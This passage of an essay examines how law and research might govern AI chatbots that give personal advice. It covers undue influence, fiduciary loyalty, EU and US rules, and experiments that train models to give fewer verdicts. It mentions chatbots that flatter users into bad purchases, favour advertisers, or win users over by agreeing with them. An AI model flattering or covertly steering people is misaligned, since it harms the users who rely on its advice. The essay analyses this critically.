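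Allcard still lost, because she waited about six years after leaving to make her claim. By then she was free of Skinner's influence and could have taken advice from anyone. Two of the three appeal judges held that she had waited too long, while the third would have let her recover what remained of the stock.

The House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001) sets out the modern test for undue influence. A claimant normally has to show that she trusted the other party with her affairs, or was under their influence, and that the transaction calls for an explanation. The other party must then produce evidence that she acted freely. In some relationships, such as solicitor and client or doctor and patient, the law presumes the influence, but the transaction must still call for an explanation. Otherwise, a child's birthday present to a parent would look suspicious.

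The Court of Appeal's *Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (2002) shows how strict the test can be. A retired teacher in his seventies gave £297,005, nearly 92% of the assets he could readily spend, to a neighbour who shopped and cooked for him. Cashing in his investments exposed him to a tax bill of almost £50,000, and the neighbour never told him the total he had given. The trial judge found that he had meant to make the gift, but the appeal judges asked whether he had made it "only after full, free and informed thought about it", and set the gift aside.

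Independent advice has proved a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The House of Lords considered cases in which wives had put up their homes as security for their husbands' debts. According to Estates Gazette, a bank could protect such a wife by explaining the risks to her at a private meeting and urging her to see a lawyer. Most banks instead asked for written confirmation that she had seen one. Mondaq's *For richer for poorer until debt do us part* reports that wives complained the lawyers' advice was "perfunctory in the extreme". The House of Lords recognised that someone can fully understand a transaction and still act under another person's influence.

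The main limitation of undue influence for AI advisors is that it undoes only gifts and contracts. If the nurse resigns on a chatbot's advice, the company that runs it has received nothing from her that a court could order it to return. The rule would suit cases where a bank's chatbot sold her an expensive fund, or a company's chatbot persuaded a lonely user to buy a costly subscription. Chat records might show how much the customer trusted the chatbot. The company could cite a line telling the customer to consult a professional, but that would be even weaker evidence than a lawyer's certificate that the customer decided freely. A second chatbot might be a poor independent adviser, since different models often give similar answers.

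Time would also be a problem, because a user might take years to notice that a chatbot had flattered her into a bad purchase, whereas Allcard knew what she had given and to whom.

### Loyalty

Courts usually consider undue influence after the money has gone, but fiduciary duty, which requires care as well as loyalty, binds an advisor from the start. It developed largely around trustees, who manage property for people who often cannot check on them. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took the new lease himself. The Lord Chancellor made him hand over the lease and its profits, even though the child could not have obtained it. Trustees would have little reason to try to renew a child's lease if they could keep it for themselves when they failed.

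US law applies a milder version to investment advisers. In 1963 the Supreme Court held that a firm had to disclose its practice of buying shares, recommending them to its subscribers and selling its own once the price rose. An adviser must still give suitable advice, but a client can consent to a conflict of interest that the adviser has fully explained. This is a serious weakness if clients ignore the explanation. In the Bayreuth experiment with two funds, telling investors about the bank's interest made no detectable difference to their choices.

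Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, confirmed in 2017 that the same duties cover automated investment services. In 2022 the brokerage Charles Schwab agreed to pay $187 million over its automated service, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. According to the SEC, Schwab had not told clients that the cash in their portfolios would lower their returns in most market conditions, even though Schwab's own analysis showed this. Schwab made money by lending out that cash. The regulator could act for all the clients, few of whom would have noticed the loss or sued over it.

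### What the law requires of chatbots

These duties fall on businesses that give investment advice, and it is much less clear when a general-purpose chatbot counts as one. US law on advisers covers people paid to advise others about securities, but excludes genuine publishers of general, impersonal commentary. If a couple describe their savings to ChatGPT, its answer is more personal than a newspaper column, but they may pay nothing for it, or may subscribe mainly for help with other things.

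In the UK, a business needs authorisation to recommend particular investments to individuals. Authorised firms must aim for good outcomes for their customers, who can take complaints to a free ombudsman. Someone who loses money after asking a general-purpose chatbot normally cannot use the ombudsman. EU law requires firms that give investment advice to check that it suits the client, and they remain responsible for the advice when they use AI to produce it.

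For other personal advice, the EU's AI Act has the broadest rules. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm, either through manipulative or deceptive techniques or by exploiting people's age, disability or poverty. A separate rule, due to apply from August 2026, requires developers to make clear that users are dealing with an AI. The ban on manipulation resembles the legal doctrine of undue influence but doesn't require a gift. It would be hard to apply to ordinary flattery, because a court would have to find both manipulation and significant harm.

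The UK regulates AI advisors mainly through general consumer, data protection and online safety law. In the US, federal law prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices, and some states have added rules for companion chatbots, which are designed to maintain a relationship with the user. Since November 2025, New York has required operators of these chatbots to look for signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. California introduced similar rules in January 2026, with extra protection for children. Illinois has banned AI from providing therapy. These laws deal mostly with disclosure, crises and manipulation, and offer little guidance on how a chatbot should advise someone on a major decision such as whether to marry.

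### Divided loyalty

The law professor Jack Balkin has proposed that companies holding people's data, such as Facebook and Google, should owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, as doctors and lawyers do. His reason for treating them as "information fiduciaries" is that users depend on them and cannot easily protect themselves. Pozen reports in *Balkanization on Balkinization* (2019) that lawmakers from both main US parties took an interest and that Mark Zuckerberg "sounded supportive notes". The idea fits AI advisors at least as well, since people tell chatbots things they might never post online.

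Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, argue, among other objections, that the information fiduciary model would divide directors' loyalties. Directors already owe duties to shareholders, and a company that earns money by watching its users and holding their attention may profit from practices a loyal adviser would avoid. Piety, in *Radical Skepticism About Information Fiduciaries*, agrees that the model's supporters are "a bit fuzzy" about how to reconcile duties to shareholders with duties to users. Khan and Pozen conclude that the model "could cure at most a small fraction of the problems", as quoted in LPE Project's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*. They also fear that it would make lawmakers complacent about the companies' size and power, and less willing to regulate them more strictly.

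The conflict with shareholders does not by itself rule out a legal duty to users, because directors must obey the law even when this reduces profits. The two biggest independent chatbot companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Only shareholders, not users, can sue to enforce that balance.

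Deciding what loyalty requires is harder. A court could easily condemn a chatbot that secretly recommended an advertiser's worse product, but it would struggle with a version that users liked better because it agreed with them more. The company could argue that it had given users what they wanted, a defense that would not work for a doctor who prescribed whatever patients asked for. A narrow duty that banned paid influence on answers and made companies give up any profit from it would be easier to enforce than a general duty of loyalty, but it would not cover sycophancy.

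### Exit

Skinner told Allcard that she was bound for life, whereas chatbot users can easily try a rival. The main obstacle to switching is the personal history they would leave behind. In the EU and the UK, data protection law generally lets people obtain the data they have given a company in a form that another company's software can read. This should cover what a user typed, but it is less clear whether it covers the company's own conclusions, such as a summary describing the user as anxious about money. Exporting a history is possible in practice, since the 52 donors in the study by Cheng and colleagues downloaded their ChatGPT or Claude histories and uploaded them to the researchers' tool a day or more later.

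Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, would go further and let users own the core of their AI system. If their records were stored separately from the model that processes them, users could change models and keep their history. He also wants a marketplace of competing agents. But if a history is easy to move, a controlling husband could demand a copy of everything his wife has confided.

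Time limits help people who would otherwise keep putting off leaving. An AI agent's permission to handle someone's money could lapse after three months unless the owner renewed it, and a chatbot could ask once a year which personal details it should keep. People might click "renew" without thinking, much as banks accepted certificates of advice. An expiry date also doesn't restore a lost skill, whereas an apprentice was supposed to have learned the trade by the end of his contract.

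### Training chatbots to decide less

Developers can try to prevent some of this dependence by changing how the AI answers. Cheng and colleagues call a reply oracular if it does what an oracle-style request asks. If someone asks "Should I do a PhD?", telling them to do one is oracular, with or without reasons. Helping them reflect or giving them facts about PhD programmes is not oracular.

The researchers tried two ways of making replies less oracular. In the simpler one, they added a sentence about the user's goal to each question. The model consistently gave fewer oracular replies when told that the user wanted to work the matter out alone. It gave more when told that the user wanted a fast answer. A general instruction to think about users' long-term goals was not enough.

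When each model chose the goal itself, three large commercial models treated a fast answer as the user's goal 47% to 58% of the time, compared with at most 8% for four small open models. All the test questions had originally received oracular replies, so these rates may not hold for personal questions in general.

The other method was further training. The researchers took 6,821 questions with oracular replies and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a less oracular reply to each. They then trained the four small models on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, to make the less oracular replies more likely and the oracular ones less likely.

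Like ordinary training on human ratings, this method turns a score gap d into a predicted preference, but it calculates d from the model's own probabilities. Suppose training has made the preferred reply ten times as likely as it was at first, and the other reply a tenth as likely. The ratio of their probabilities has then grown by a factor of 100, whose natural logarithm is about 4.6. The researchers multiplied this by 0.1, which gives a d of 0.46 and a predicted preference of about 61%. Training keeps adjusting the model to raise that figure across all the pairs. This training reduced oracular replies about as much as the added sentences did.

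After the changes, the models that became least oracular also got the lowest quality scores from an automatic grader, partly because they asked more clarifying questions, which the grader rated as less helpful. Such graders are trained on people's ratings of single replies, so they tend to underrate questions whose benefit comes later.

People's own judgments were more evenly split. When 198 people compared pairs of replies, those asked which they preferred chose the less oracular one 46% of the time, while those asked which would better help them develop their own interpretation chose it 53% of the time. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant, but 53% is not reliably different from an even split. People therefore did not clearly see the less oracular replies as better, even for their intended purpose.

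Gemini also generated the preferred replies and was the main judge of whether a reply was oracular, though its labels agreed fairly well with those of two human annotators. Cheng and colleagues did not test whether people who received the new replies thought harder or chose better.

### An AI that asks questions

Koralus gives a philosophical reason for preferring questions. He thinks that as life grows more complicated, people may be unable to handle all their choices without AI, but with it they may drift into "autocomplete for life", in which a system's priorities replace their own. He is especially wary of nudges, which steer people by changing how options appear without removing any, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension unless they opt out. An AI could nudge someone in most of their decisions and tailor the nudges to them.

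His alternative is an AI modelled on a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure a student considers the main questions on a subject but does not try to win the student over. The aim is what he calls erotetic equilibrium, a state in which a person's judgment would stay the same whichever relevant questions they considered next. For example, a hurried diner who usually orders fish might switch to a dish labelled "most popular" for fear of missing out. The new choice is not in equilibrium if a minute's thought would lead the diner to choose the fish again. On this view, a change of mind is still the person's own even if someone else asked the question that led to it.

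The nurse's tutor might ask who would look after her sick parent, whether she could return to her old job, and what she would do if the clinic closed. If she still wants to move after answering, her decision is sturdier than one based on a recommendation alone.

Koralus admits that questions can manipulate too. A chatbot that asked a user only about her parent would steer her as surely as one that told her to stay. He therefore requires the system itself to seek the truth and to draw its questions from communities the user has chosen. These requirements still leave gaps, because a woman who chose a community where nobody divorces might never hear the questions she most needs. His paper outlines a design but does not test it on users.

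### When people want a plain answer

Someone who asks what to do and gets five questions back may reasonably feel patronised. If adults are free to take advice from whomever they like, a developer who decides they should work things out for themselves is being paternalistic, even if the aim is to protect their autonomy.

The donors' preferences partly support this objection. Of the 52 donors, 24 wanted direction and help with their own thinking equally, 22 wanted more help with their thinking, and 6 wanted more direction. A chatbot that never gave its view would therefore disappoint 30 of them, and one that only gave verdicts would disappoint 46. They answered after seeing a report on their own use, which surprised many of them and may have made independence sound more attractive.

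Donors' wishes also varied with circumstances. One donor asked AI to make decisions when "under stress, or facing big decisions", but preferred to work things out alone when life was normal. An AI that agreed would be deciding for this person when a mistake could do the most damage, while one that refused would be withholding help when they felt least able to cope. After seeing their reports, 19 donors said they intended to use AI less as an oracle, which suggests that what some people want on reflection differs from what they ask for in the moment.

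Developers' published principles differ. OpenAI's August 2025 rule on break-ups says ChatGPT should ask questions and not give a verdict, and OpenAI later added guidance to its published rules that ChatGPT should support users' ties with other people. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, while someone who relies on Claude for emotional support may welcome help finding other support as well. Anthropic's test fits the donors' mixed preferences better than a ban on verdicts. But it requires Claude to guess what a user would endorse, and the commercial models in the oracle tests guessed "a fast answer" about half the time.

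A chatbot could often ask whether the user wants its opinion or help in reaching their own, instead of guessing. Some questions need a plain answer whichever the user prefers. If a woman asks whether it is normal for her husband to lock her in the house, the chatbot should say that it is not and tell her where she can get help. If a couple is paying 25% interest on a credit card, it should tell them that clearing the debt almost certainly beats investing. Asking questions is more useful when the answer depends on what the person values, such as when a woman is deciding whether to marry a man who does not want children.

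Even then, a chatbot that favors one option should say so if asked, because a hidden opinion can still shape its choice of questions. It could tell the nurse to take the job unless her parent is likely to need much more care this year. She would have her plain answer and could judge for herself whether the exception applied.
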